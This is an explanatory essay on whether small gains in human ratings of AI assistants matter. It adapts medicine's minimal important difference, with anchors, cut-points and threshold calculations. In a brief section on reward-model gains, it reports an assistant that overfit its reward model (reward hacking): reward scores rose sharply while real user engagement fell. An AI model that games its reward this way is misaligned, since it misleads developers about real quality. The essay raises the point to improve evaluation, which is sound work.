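# How large a gain in human ratings of AI responses matters, and whether reward models deliver it

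## Human ratings, reward models and the smallest difference that matters

Companies that build AI chat assistants improve them partly by asking people which responses they like. A person reads two responses to the same request and picks one, or gives each a score. The company collects thousands of these judgements and uses them to train a reward model, a second AI model that estimates, as a number, how well people would rate a response to a given request. Developers then use the reward model to train the next version of the assistant, or have the assistant write several responses and keep the one with the highest score. If the method works, people rate the new version above the old one. This increase in ratings is the reward-model gain, and it is often small.

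*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, human raters compared new versions with their predecessors. The new version's win rate, the percentage of comparisons it won, was between 50.2% and 52.5%, where 50% means no preference either way.

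At the top of that range, the new model would win 5,250 of a hypothetical 10,000 comparisons. If the two models were really equal, a split at least that uneven would occur about six times in ten million. That probability is the p-value, and it is small enough to make the result statistically significant by any usual standard. But someone who compared the two models 40 times would, on average, pick the new one 21 times and the old one 19, which hardly anyone could distinguish from coin tosses. In ordinary use, people mostly see only one response, so they have nothing to compare it with.

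The p-value depends on how many comparisons the raters make as well as on how far apart the models are. With 1,000 comparisons instead of 10,000, the same 52.5% gives a p-value of 0.11, which most researchers would call inconclusive. Even a win rate of 50.2% would pass the usual 5% test after about 240,000 comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a planning rule that a team needs about 2.63/δ² judgements for a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, where δ is the distance of the win rate from one half. For 52.5%, that is roughly 4,200 judgements. Lee worries about the opposite mistake, where a team collects too few judgements, finds no significant difference and concludes that the models are equal.

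A 52.5% win rate may still be important. It could come from a model that is slightly better on every request, or from one that is no different on 95% of requests and that everybody prefers on the other 5%, since 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525. If the old model gave the wrong dose of a medicine on those few requests, the improvement matters a good deal. The same problem arises in health research. As Brożek, Guyatt and Schünemann (2006) point out in *How a well-grounded minimal important difference can enhance transparency of labelling claims*, a group whose average barely changes can still contain patients who benefit noticeably, and a fall of 2 mm Hg in blood pressure is trivial for one person yet may mean fewer strokes across a population. The size of the average gain therefore cannot establish whether an improvement matters, and deciding that requires information from outside the ratings.

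### How people give ratings

The simplest format is the side-by-side choice. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor writes a prompt and gets responses from two unnamed models that the site picks. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the visitor's four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The vote records which response the visitor prefers but not by how much, so a response that is slightly clearer and one that saves the user an afternoon each count as one win.

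Lee discards ties when computing the win rate, which is common and makes differences easier to detect. But if 30 of every 100 votes are ties, a 52.5% win rate among the rest means about 37 votes for the new model and 33 for the old. The new model's net advantage is then 3.5 votes in 100, compared with 5 in 100 when ties are excluded. Lee also finds that ties are concentrated in comparisons where the models are close, so the correction matters most for small gains.

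Some teams also ask how strong the preference is. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. In other formats, people rate each response separately. On a 1–7 scale, they choose one of seven grades, while on a slider they choose any point on a line, which the software converts to a number from 0 (or 1) to 100. The best-known slider data for AI responses come from PRISM, a 2023 study of 1,500 participants in which the line ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and participants couldn't see the numbers. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the median gap in these data between a participant's highest and lowest ratings of responses to the same prompt was 52 points.

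The rating format can change what a study finds. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants and had each one talk to four models, then rank them and rate them on a 0–100 slider. Two of the models had been further trained on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's ratings pooled together and the other with an adjustment for each individual. The rankings showed no significant difference between these two, but the slider ratings did, favouring the individual version by 1.46 points. A finer scale gets more information from each judgement, so it can detect smaller differences, but that doesn't show whether 1.46 points out of 100 is enough to matter.

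The same study suggests how noisy such judgements are. Kirk and colleagues turned each participant's slider ratings of four conversations into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person gave directly. The two agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of people smooths out this noise, but for a single person, a gap of a point or two is well within the range in which their own answers disagree.

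### From choices to a reward model, and from win rates to Elo points

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that puts out a single number, the score r. For training they use pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores, links the two scores to the probability of the choice:

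P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the penalty is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 higher, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13; if it scores 2 lower, the penalty is 2.13. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, so that responses people chose score above those they rejected.

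Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to every score would leave the differences unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. The difference between two scores reflects how predictably people choose one response over the other. If everyone prefers the response with the friendlier opening line, the scores may be far apart even though nobody cares much about the opening line.

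Elo points are the same relation on another scale. The system comes from chess, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that Chatbot Arena computes its model ratings with Elo and Bradley–Terry methods. If one model stands d Elo points above another, its expected win rate is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), or, turned round, d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

For 52.5%, p/(1 − p) is 0.525/0.475 = 1.105. The base-10 logarithm of that is 0.0435, and 400 times this is about 17 Elo points. Close to 50%, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Elo points, as *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) derives. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put one unit of reward score at about 174 Elo points, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10.

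| Win rate | Elo difference | Difference in reward score | Net wins per 100 comparisons | Judgements needed, by Lee's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | about 660,000 |
| 52.5% | 17 | 0.10 | 5 | about 4,200 |
| 55% | 35 | 0.20 | 10 | about 1,050 |
| 64% | 100 | 0.58 | 28 | about 130 |

The Elo and reward score columns restate the win rate on different scales. A gain of 17 Elo points is the same result as winning 52.5% of the time, though it may sound larger.

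A difference in ratings can also be small because the raters miss differences in quality. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had contractors compare models of different sizes. Elo scores rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then hardly changed up to 52 billion. The researchers thought it more likely that the contractors, who had only simple instructions and a reason to work fast, had missed a difference than that the two largest models were equally good. Better-trained raters might have reported a larger gain from the same two models.

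### Three things called a reward-model gain

Papers on reward models report improvements of at least three kinds, and it is easy to take one for another.

One measure of a reward model is its accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of response pairs in which it gives the known better answer the higher score. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on about 40,000 human comparisons and reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1% for the top model on the original leaderboard. This gain is large, but benchmark accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the responses users see, which come from the assistant that the reward model helped train.

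A more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better assistant. Wang and colleagues trained the same assistant with three different reward models. The one with 82.4% accuracy on RM-Bench raised the assistant's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult requests, from 62.4 to 69.8. An older reward model with only 70.7% on RM-Bench raised it to 80.7. Each reward model came with its own set of training prompts, which may explain part of the difference. AI judges marked these tests, so even the higher score does not show a gain in human ratings.

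Gains can also be measured by the reward model's own score. This score is likely to overstate the improvement because the same reward model guided the training, which pushes the assistant towards whatever scores highly, including responses that score highly by mistake. At Meta, new versions had win rates of 50.2% to 52.5% against their predecessors when judged by human raters, and 53.6% to 57.6% when judged by the reward model. These correspond to gains of 1 to 17 Elo points from human ratings and 25 to 53 from the reward model.

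On prompts from real users, the reward model gave the twelfth version a win rate of 70.7%, well above the usual range. But when Meta ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions, the new version drew in almost no additional users (up 0.05%), and those who did engage did so 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the assistant had learned the quirks of the reward model. They now aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

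The third measure is the gain in human ratings of the resulting assistant over a stated baseline, such as the previous version. Only this measure can be compared directly with the threshold, because the threshold is itself a difference in human ratings. The other two might predict this gain, but someone has to check the prediction with people. Replacing those people with AI is risky when gains are small. Kirk and colleagues had a language model play each of their participants and rank that participant's actual conversations. Its rankings recovered the broad order of the four models being compared but swapped the top two, the pair that people had found hardest to separate.

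### The smallest difference that patients call important

Medicine had this problem decades earlier. By the late 1980s many clinical trials used questionnaires about breathlessness, tiredness or mood as main outcomes, and a trial might report that a drug raised the average score by 0.3. Doctors understood outcomes such as heart attacks, but they did not know how much a change of 0.3 on a questionnaire meant.

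*Measurement of health status* (Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt, 1989) proposed using a second, plainer question to interpret changes in questionnaire scores. Patients with chronic heart and lung disease filled in questionnaires on breathlessness, fatigue and emotional function, and the researchers compared changes in their scores with global ratings of change, which are overall judgements of whether things have got better or worse and by how much. In three studies, the smallest change that counted as important was about 0.5 per item on a seven-point scale. The researchers called this the minimal clinically important difference. *Distribution- and anchor-based methods to determine the minimally important difference* (Ousmen, Touraine and colleagues, 2018) quotes a definition of it as "the smallest change in an outcome that a patient would identify as important".

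Researchers now call the plainer question an anchor, meaning a second measure that is understandable on its own and helps interpret the first. Brożek and colleagues later tightened the definition of the smallest difference that matters, requiring that informed patients perceive the difference as important and that it would lead the patient or doctor to consider changing treatment. This version seems more useful for AI assistants, where the practical question is whether anybody would do something differently, such as switch products or pay more.

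The half-point rule spread well beyond the patients it came from, though it describes only how much a person's own score changes over time when that person feels a little better or worse. In a comparison of two AI models, the same person or different people rate the two models' responses, and no one's health changes. The smallest difference that matters between the responses need not equal the smallest change that matters in a person's health.

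Psychologists have adopted the idea under the name "smallest effect size of interest". Anvari and Lakens begin *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* with a case much like the 52.5% win rate, in which an experiment raises people's happiness by 0.3 on a five-point scale. The increase is statistically significant, but nobody can say whether it matters. They say that setting a threshold lets researchers choose a sample large enough to detect an effect of that size. It also lets them show that an effect is too small to matter, which an ordinary significance test cannot do.

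To demonstrate the method, Anvari and Lakens had 775 people fill in a mood questionnaire twice, a few days apart, and say whether they felt more positive, less positive or the same. Compared with people who felt the same, those who felt a little more positive had moved up by 0.26 points on the five-point scale, and those who felt a little less positive had moved down by 0.39. So even within one questionnaire, the threshold depended on the direction of the change. Anvari and Lakens recommend that researchers estimate the threshold again for their own measure and population rather than reuse these figures.

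### Why the spread of the ratings cannot set the threshold

Using an anchor requires someone to choose it and collect the data. The alternative is a distribution-based threshold, which uses only the spread or the noise of the ratings. The usual unit is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. An effect divided by the standard deviation is called Cohen's d, and the psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In medicine, half a standard deviation is the most common choice. Ousmen and colleagues reviewed 46 cancer studies that set such thresholds; 40 used the spread of the scores, and 36 of those 40 included half a standard deviation.

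Suppose a new model gains an average of 5 points on a 0–100 slider. If the raters are a trained panel whose ratings have a standard deviation of 10, the gain is half a standard deviation and passes. If they are members of the public whose ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the same gain for the same responses is only 0.2 standard deviations and fails. A team could therefore get its model to pass by recruiting raters who are more alike. Brożek and colleagues name this dependence on how much ratings vary as one of two basic limits of the method. The other is that a standard deviation has no intuitive meaning.

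Converting Cohen's benchmarks into win rates does not make them better justified as thresholds. If the ratings of two models follow bell curves of equal width, and we compare a random response from each, then d = 0.2 corresponds to a win rate of about 56% and d = 0.5 to about 64%. Cohen described the benchmarks as "arbitrary conventions" for use when nothing better is available.

A better argument for half a standard deviation is that some researchers have found it often falls near the threshold derived from patients' own judgements, so it might serve as a quick approximation. The evidence is mixed. Jayadevappa and colleagues (2017) collected estimates for 90 health questionnaires and found that the two methods give different answers. Turner, Schünemann and colleagues compared the methods on two quality-of-life questionnaires and two indices of disease activity that physicians fill in, and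 reached the conclusion in their title, *The minimal detectable change cannot reliably replace the minimal important difference*. Even if the approximation always worked in medicine, it might not work for AI responses. Testing it there would first require thresholds from anchors to compare it with.

Nobody seems to have established the smallest difference in human ratings of AI responses that matters. The closest work is Lee's, which takes the size of a meaningful improvement as given and calculates how many judgements are needed to detect it. Some data that could help set a threshold already exist. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, asked the people who rated their models what they would pay for each one. Without an anchor, researchers may be tempted to borrow the half-point rule from 1989. Half a point on a seven-point scale is one twelfth of the distance from bottom to top, or about 8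 points on a 0–100 slider. No study of AI users yet shows whether that threshold is too strict or too lenient.

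## Choosing an anchor and its cut-point

A research team that wants to anchor ratings of AI responses must choose an anchor, such as minutes saved or money, and a cut-point, which is the smallest difference on the anchor that matters. Health researchers have developed fairly good tests for choosing the anchor. The cut-point is a value judgement, and a user, a company and a public body could each defend a different cut-point.

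### Five kinds of anchor

The most direct anchor is a person's comparison of responses from two models. After seeing both, the person answers a question such as "For what you needed, was the second response much better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse or much worse?" Annotators already give labels like these for training data, and the labels can serve as an anchor if the same people also rate each response separately. The team can then see how many slider points separate two responses when people call one slightly better.

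People can also report whether they would use the assistant again for a similar task, whether they acted on its advice, and how many minutes it saved them. These reports are closer to real consequences than a preference is, though people misremember and guess. Brożek and colleagues show how such an anchor can help interpret a health score. On a physical-function questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, 32% of patients with a score of 40 can walk one block without difficulty, compared with 50% at a score of 50 and 79% at 60. The 10-point difference between 40 and 50 therefore corresponds to 18 more patients per 100 who can walk a block without difficulty, and the difference between 50 and 60 to 29 more. A team with slider ratings could likewise calculate what share of people would use the assistant again after rating it 60, 70 or 80.

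Willingness to pay expresses the difference in money. Researchers might ask people the most they would pay each week to have the new version rather than the old one. The answers depend on how the question is asked and on what people can afford, but almost anyone can judge whether 25 cents a week is a lot.

Instead of asking users questions, a company that runs an assistant can log whether they come back the next week, continue the conversation, or regenerate a response. These data are plentiful but hard to interpret. A user may continue the conversation because the response was interesting or because it failed to answer the question.

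The last candidate is the outcome of the task, for example whether the code passed its tests or the student passed the exam. Health researchers disagree about how highly to rank such anchors. In *The anchor design of anchor-based method*, Zhang, Xi and Huang (2023) reviewed 340 studies and recommended objective anchors over people's own judgements, which depend on memory. Only 20 of the studies used an objective anchor, partly because many diseases offer no suitable one. Brożek and colleagues would rule out laboratory measures that patients do not care about in themselves, such as the volume of air a person can blow out. For AI responses, an objective outcome satisfies both positions when the user wants it for its own sake, as with working code. A benchmark score does not help anyone understand what a rating is worth to a user. Many conversations, such as advice about a quarrel with a friend,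 have no agreed outcome to measure.

| Anchor | Who can interpret it | How soon it is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | The person who saw both responses | At once | Whether anyone would act differently |
| Reported behaviour | Users and most outsiders | At once for intentions, days or weeks for actions | What people forget or misjudge |
| Willingness to pay | Almost anyone | At once | Needs of people with little money, effects on others |
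| Logged behaviour | Mainly the company that runs the product | Minutes to months | Why users did what they did |
| Task outcome | Anyone who knows the task | Seconds for code, months for exams | Tone, enjoyment, tasks without a right answer |

Zhang and colleagues advise using several anchors and checking whether they give similar thresholds, because each anchor misses something. About 73% of the studies in their review used only one.

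### What makes an anchor credible

*Evaluating the credibility of anchor based estimates of minimal important differences* (Devji, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues, 2020) presents a checklist for judging published thresholds, based on 41 articles about methods. The checklist has five questions for any anchor and four more for anchors that rely on memory.

They ask whether the same patient answered both the questionnaire and the anchor, and whether the anchor is easy to understand and relevant to that patient. In an AI evaluation, a team would fail the first test if trained annotators rated the responses and product managers then judged which differences customers would care about. If the anchor is logged behaviour, the nearest equivalent is to use the raters' own logs. As for understanding, most users could say whether a response saved them time, but few whether it was well calibrated.

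The anchor must also correlate with the rating. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a linear relation with the other accounts for. Zhang and colleagues cite a common minimum of 0.3 to 0.35, or about a tenth of the variation. Devji and colleagues look for at least 0.5, or a quarter. When comparing two AI models, the team would correlate the gap between each person's two ratings with that person's answer on the anchor. If the correlation is close to zero, people who answer "slightly better" have similar rating gaps to those who answer "about the same", so the gap cannot serve as a threshold.

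Some researchers abandon an anchor for this reason. In *Lung function and collagen 1a levels are associated with changes*, a study of people with tuberculosis and HIV, the correlation between walking distance and a symptom questionnaire was only 0.28, so the researchers used half a standard deviation as the threshold instead. That threshold has all the weaknesses of others based on spread.

A very high correlation between the anchor and the rating can also be a warning. Zhang and colleagues advise against using one item of a questionnaire as the anchor for the whole questionnaire, because that item is not an outside measure. A team would make the same mistake if it asked people to score a response from 0 to 100, then asked whether the response was good and used that answer as the anchor. Any bias in the rating would carry over to the anchor.

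The fourth question is whether the threshold is estimated precisely enough. Devji and colleagues consider whether the verdict on a treatment would differ between the two ends of the threshold's 95% confidence interval. Suppose the threshold for AI responses is 4 slider points, with an interval from 1 to 7. A gain of 3 points passes at the lower end and fails at the upper end, so the team cannot classify it, however precisely it has measured the gain.

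Finally, the cut-point should mark a difference that is small but important. One study of hip-surgery patients met this standard by using the average change in pain score among those who said their pain was "a little better". A back-pain study fell short because its only category for deterioration was "worse", which could mean slightly worse or much worse. A weight-loss study grouped together everyone who had lost at least 5% of their weight, so people who had lost 5% counted the same as people who had lost 50%. An AI team would make the same mistakes if it offered only "better", "same" and "worse", or if it counted everyone who saved at least one minute as slightly improved, including those who saved several hours.

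The four remaining questions apply when patients compare their present state with an earlier one. Patients can often remember their earlier state for up to four weeks, according to Devji and colleagues, but over months they tend to confuse change with their current state. The anchor should therefore correlate with the scores at both the start and the end, and appreciably more strongly with the change than with the final score. Raters rely heavily on memory when they judge whether this month's assistant is better than last month's, but hardly need it when they compare two responses on one screen.

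Pairs of assessors who independently used the checklist agreed well on the six questions with enough data. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.70 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The assessors were extensively trained graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, so other users might agree less. Devji and colleagues had not formally tested the checklist's validity, although in other work its criteria explained part of the variation between published thresholds.

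### How often published thresholds fail

Many published thresholds do poorly on these questions. In *The minimal important difference of patient-reported outcome measures*, Barbosa-Silva, Calixtre and colleagues (2024) applied the checklist to 78 anchor-based thresholds for questionnaires about urinary incontinence in women and rated all of them as having low credibility.

The anchors were mostly sensible. Patients had answered both measures for all 78 estimates, and the anchor was understandable for 75. But 61 estimates were not precise enough, and 42 used a cut-point that did not mark a small but important difference. For 63, too much time had passed between the two measurements, usually more than two or three months. The original studies gave no correlation for 24.

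The reviewers rated all 78 estimates "low" partly because their own scoring rule required only one negative answer for that rating. Devji and colleagues had deliberately provided no overall score, because the weight of each question depends on the context. The ratings therefore mean that each estimate had at least one recognised flaw, and some may still be useful as rough guides.

The data that Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected also show how much a threshold can vary with the anchor and cut-point. One study of women treated without surgery estimated the threshold for a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 300. The threshold was 6 points when the anchor was a slight improvement in the patient's overall impression, 11 points for a drop of one category on a severity index, and 22 points for a moderate improvement in a diary of leaks. The confidence interval around the 6-point estimate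 ran from an improvement of 19 points to a worsening of 6 or 7, so that estimate alone could not establish that the threshold was above zero.

The same problem appears outside incontinence research. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, 165 of 340 studies did not test whether the anchor correlated with the measure. Carrasco-Labra, Devji and colleagues (2022), in *Serious reporting deficiencies exist in minimal important difference studies*, examined 5,324 estimates and found that 66% came without a reported correlation. Who answers the anchor also matters. *The Meaning and Reliability of Minimal Important Differences (MIDs)* covers 29 thresholds for skin-disease measures that doctors complete, and for 16 of them a doctor or investigator, rather than the patient, also answered the anchor. AI companies face a similar temptation to ask paid annotators instead of users, because annotators are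 easier to reach. Reporting the correlation, at least, would take a team almost no effort.

### Asking for the rating and the anchor in one sitting

The cheapest way to collect anchor data is to put the anchor question right after the rating, but one answer may then influence the other. A person who has just given a response 85 out of 100 may say they would use the assistant again partly to be consistent. That would raise the correlation between the two measures and could let an unsuitable anchor pass the correlation test.

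In *Validity of the Anchor in Estimating the Smallest Subjectively Experienced Difference*, Anvari (2023) tested one part of this problem, the order of the questions. On two consecutive days, 903 people rated how strongly they felt ten positive and ten negative emotions, each on a five-point scale. On the second day they also answered anchor questions about how positive and how negative they felt compared with the day before. A random 440 answered the anchor questions before the emotion ratings, and the other 463 answered them after.

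Whether people saw the anchor first or last seemed to make little difference. Those who felt a little less positive had dropped by 0.54 points if they saw it first and 0.56 if they saw it last. Those who felt a little more positive had risen by 0.20 and 0.15. The widest gap was among people who felt a little more negative, at 0.41 and 0.26, but there were only 137 of them and the difference was not statistically significant. From the whole sample, Anvari concludes that any effect of order on the ratings is probably smaller than 0.2 standard deviations.

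This is more reassuring about the ratings than about the thresholds, because the thresholds are small. For people who felt a little more positive, the confidence interval for the effect of order ran from −0.07 to 0.17 points, and its upper end is nearly as large as the threshold. Both groups also answered the two measures in one sitting. If this makes people's answers more consistent whichever question comes first, the effect would be the same in both groups and would not show up in Anvari's comparison.

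The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about relying on people's memory, even over a single day. For positive mood, the anchor answers correlated at 0.45 with the second day's score and 0.01 with the first day's. The gap shrinks after adjusting for the strong correlation between the two days' scores, but people still seem to have judged the change largely by how they felt when they answered.

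An AI team could run the missing experiment by asking a random half of its raters the anchor question straight away and the other half a day later. If the correlation is much lower after the delay, answering both questions in one sitting probably accounted for some of it, though forgetting would also lower the correlation. The team could also check against logged behaviour and task outcomes, which don't depend on a second answer from the rater. Randomising the order of the questions is still worthwhile because it takes no extra effort and shows the team whether order matters for its own questions.

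### When patients compared themselves with each other

In health research, the closest precedent for comparing two AI models comes from studies in which patients met and compared themselves with one another, rather than with how they remembered feeling earlier.

In *Assessing the clinical importance of symptomatic improvements* (Redelmeier and Lorig, 1993), people with arthritis talked one-to-one, and each then judged whether their own disability was much better, somewhat better, about the same, somewhat worse or much worse than the other person's. The researchers already had everyone's score on a 0-to-3 disability questionnaire, so they could link each judgement to a difference in scores. In the first group of 46 participants, scores had to differ by about 0.19 on average before people moved from "about the same" to "somewhat better". In a second group of 57, the figure was 0.23.

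The correlation between score differences and judgements was 0.41. This meets the usual minimum of 0.3 but not the 0.5 that Devji and colleagues want, so even a careful study of this type can miss the stricter threshold.

Redelmeier, Guyatt and Goldstein (1996), in *Assessing the minimal important difference in symptoms*, checked whether comparisons between patients give the same threshold as change over time. In 112 patients with chronic lung disease, the comparisons gave a threshold of 0.5 on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.4 to 0.7), similar to the earlier figure from patients' memories of their own change. This is some evidence that the two methods can agree, but it comes from one questionnaire and one disease.

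The method needs little change to work for AI responses. Each person rates two responses separately and then compares them, and the team looks for the rating gap at which answers shift from "about the same" to "slightly better". In one respect the method should work better here, because raters can read both responses in full, whereas an arthritis patient knows their own disability from daily life and the other person's only from a conversation.

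Redelmeier and Lorig found that less disabled participants tended to have a lower threshold than more disabled ones. If something similar holds for AI responses, the rating gap people notice between two good responses could differ from the gap they notice between two poor ones, and a single threshold for the whole scale would be wrong for both.

People can also notice a difference without caring about it. Redelmeier, Bayoumi and colleagues (1997) used the same approach for walking distance and found that patients stopped choosing "about the same" when distances differed by 54 metres. They describe this as the smallest difference noticeable to patients. A user might likewise notice that one response is slightly better written but not want to change assistants. "Slightly better" is a reasonable cut-point for what people can perceive, but deciding what is important requires a further judgement.

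### Who sets the cut-point, and when

Brożek and colleagues point out that whether a difference is worth acting on depends on the harm, cost and inconvenience of changing course. These burdens vary from person to person, so *Towards a Definition of Difference* (2001), a summary of research on osteoarthritis, recommends that researchers consider stakeholders' interests when deciding which differences are important.

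In this invented example, the anchor is minutes saved per week. A user expects to spend an hour moving to a new assistant and wants to save that much time within twelve weeks, so the user's cut-point is 5 minutes a week. A company with 2,000 employees would pay an extra $52,000 a year for the new model, which is 50 cents per employee per week. If it values working time at $30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute, its cut-point is 1 minute a week. A public agency that offers an assistant to 500,000 people and can change models at almost no cost might settle on half a minute a week, because that adds up to more than 4,000 hours a week across all of them.

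If each minute saved corresponds to 2 points on the rating slider, the threshold is 10 points for the user, 2 for the company and 1 for the agency. When a new model gains 3 points, the company and the agency can correctly conclude from the same data that the improvement is worthwhile for them, while the user correctly concludes that it is not.

The agency's position is the easiest to dispute. Somebody could object that saving half a minute is useless to each person, and that half a million useless savings don't add up to a useful one. The agency would have a better case if half a minute were the average of one person in 120 saving a full hour and the rest saving nothing. More data could show how the savings are distributed, but not whether tiny benefits to many people should count.

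Health researchers have similarly distinguished individuals from groups. In a study of rheumatology trials, Goldsmith, Boers and colleagues (1993) suggested that a patient's improvement should be at least 36% to be important, whereas a drug needs to be only 18% better than placebo.

Researchers choose quite different cut-points even for the same kind of question. *How is the minimal clinically important difference established* (Mouelhi, Jouve and colleagues, 2020) lists the choices in 41 studies that used anchors. With overall quality of life on a 1–7 scale as the anchor, one team of cancer researchers required a change of 1 point and another required 2. A stroke study used 5 on a scale of change from −7 to 7, although 2 or 3 is the usual choice for a small improvement. According to *Interpreting treatment effects in randomised trials*, a moderate difference on a seven-point scale is about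 1.0 per question, twice the familiar half-point for a small difference, so moving the cut-point from small to moderate roughly doubles the threshold.

Because of this freedom, the team must fix the cut-point before anyone sees the results. If the company in the example waited until it had seen the 3-point gain, it could adopt the agency's cut-point and announce a clear success, while a competitor could adopt the user's and call the same gain trivial. Both cut-points are defensible, so a reader couldn't tell that either side had picked the one that suited it.

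Before collecting the ratings, the team should write down the exact wording of the anchor question, the answer or amount that counts as the smallest important difference, and whose interests that choice represents. If it uses several anchors, it should also state how it will combine them or which one takes priority. A team that expects disagreement can register the user's, the company's and the agency's cut-points and report the gain against all three.

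## Calculating the threshold from anchor data

Suppose 50 people each see a response from an old model and one from a new model, without knowing which is which. They rate both on a 0–100 slider and then say how the two compare. For each person, the research team subtracts the old model's rating from the new model's. In this invented dataset, every difference is a multiple of 5, and everyone judges the new response either "about the same" or "slightly better".

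| New rating minus old | "About the same" | "Slightly better" | Share answering "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 67% |
| 15 | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| 20 | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| Everyone | 20 | 30 | 60% |

The team has chosen "slightly better" as its cut-point and now needs the corresponding rating difference. Health researchers calculate this in several ways, and for these 50 people the results range from 5 points to almost 12.

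### Averaging the ratings in each group

The mean-change method averages the rating differences of the people who answered "slightly better". Their 30 differences add up to 355, so the threshold is 355/30 = 11.8 points. Health researchers use this method more than any other, according to Vach and Saxer (2024), who compared six ways of calculating a threshold in *Anchor-based minimal important difference values are often sensitive to the distribution*.

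But the people who answered "about the same" also rated the new response higher, by 80/20 = 4 points on average. Perhaps the new response usually came second and people had become more generous by then. Because they didn't think it was better, the mean-difference method subtracts these 4 points, which gives a threshold of 7.8.

This subtraction mattered a lot in the mood study by Anvari and Lakens. In that study, 316 Dutch students and 459 British adults from Prolific, an online panel, rated their emotions twice, two or five days apart. The second time, they also answered one anchor question about positive emotions and one about negative emotions. The students' questions began "Compared to Wednesday, how would you rate", and the five possible answers ran from "much less" to "much more".

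Positive emotion scores rose by only 0.08 points among the 281 people who felt a little more positive. They fell by 0.18 among the 264 who felt the same, probably because people tend to report stronger feelings when they first fill in a questionnaire. The threshold is the difference between these two changes, 0.08 − (−0.18) = 0.26 points (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.36). For negative emotions, the thresholds were 0.33 for feeling a little more negative and 0.21 for feeling a little less negative.

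On a scale from 1 to 5, a threshold of 0.26 is 6.5% of the range. Anvari and Lakens also list their thresholds as percentages, but their 2% for feeling a little more positive is the figure before the subtraction. Applying 2% to another scale would give a threshold less than a third as large as 6.5% would.

The two anchor questions correlated with the changes in score at 0.47 and 0.42, slightly below the 0.5 that the strictest reviewers want. This may be partly because people had to recall how they felt days earlier. Anvari and Lakens describe another design that avoids this problem, in which people rate a set of faces for attractiveness and then compare the faces in pairs. The threshold is the average rating difference in pairs where they call one face a little more attractive. The invented dataset uses this design with AI responses in place of faces.

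Fifty people are too few for a usable threshold. The 95% confidence interval around the 7.8 points runs from about 4 to 12, and narrowing it to one point either side would take about 17 times as many people. Anvari and Lakens planned for 500 participants who had changed a little. Many health researchers use far fewer. In 16 of the 43 anchor-based cancer studies that Ousmen and colleagues reviewed, the smallest answer group had 20 patients or fewer.

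### Finding the difference at which answers change

Another approach is to test how well the rating difference alone predicts a person's answer. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis tries every possible cut-off, predicting "slightly better" for everyone at or above it and "about the same" for everyone below it. Sensitivity is the share of the "slightly better" group that the cut-off classifies correctly, and specificity is the same share for the "about the same" group. Researchers usually choose the cut-off with the highest sum of the two.

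A cut-off of 5 points correctly classifies 26 of the 30 people who answered "slightly better" (87%) and 10 of the 20 who answered "about the same" (50%). At 10 points the figures are 73% and 70%, and at 15 points they are 53% and 85%. The two percentages add up to 137, 143 and 138 respectively, so the ROC threshold, which is the cut-off with the highest sum, is 10 points. This result is fragile, because the threshold would be 15 if two of the people who answered "slightly better" with a difference of 10 had instead given a difference of 15.

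Terluin, Eekhout and colleagues (2015), in *Minimal important change (MIC) based on a predictive modeling approach*, proposed logistic regression as a more precise alternative. In their simulations it often gave the same threshold as the ROC method, with less random variation. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to the answers:

P("slightly better") = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C + B × d)))

Here d is the rating difference, and the computer finds the best-fitting values of B and C. In the table, the odds of "slightly better" double with every 5 points, from 1:4 at −5 to 8:1 at 20. The curve therefore fits every row exactly, with B = ln(2)/5 = 0.139 and C = −ln(2) = −0.693.

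The predictive threshold is the rating difference at which the curve equals the overall share of people who answered "slightly better", written p. At that difference, the rating gives no reason to revise the guess one would have made without it. Solving for d gives

threshold = (ln(p / (1 − p)) − C) / B.

With p = 0.6, this is (0.405 + 0.693)/0.139 = 7.9 points.

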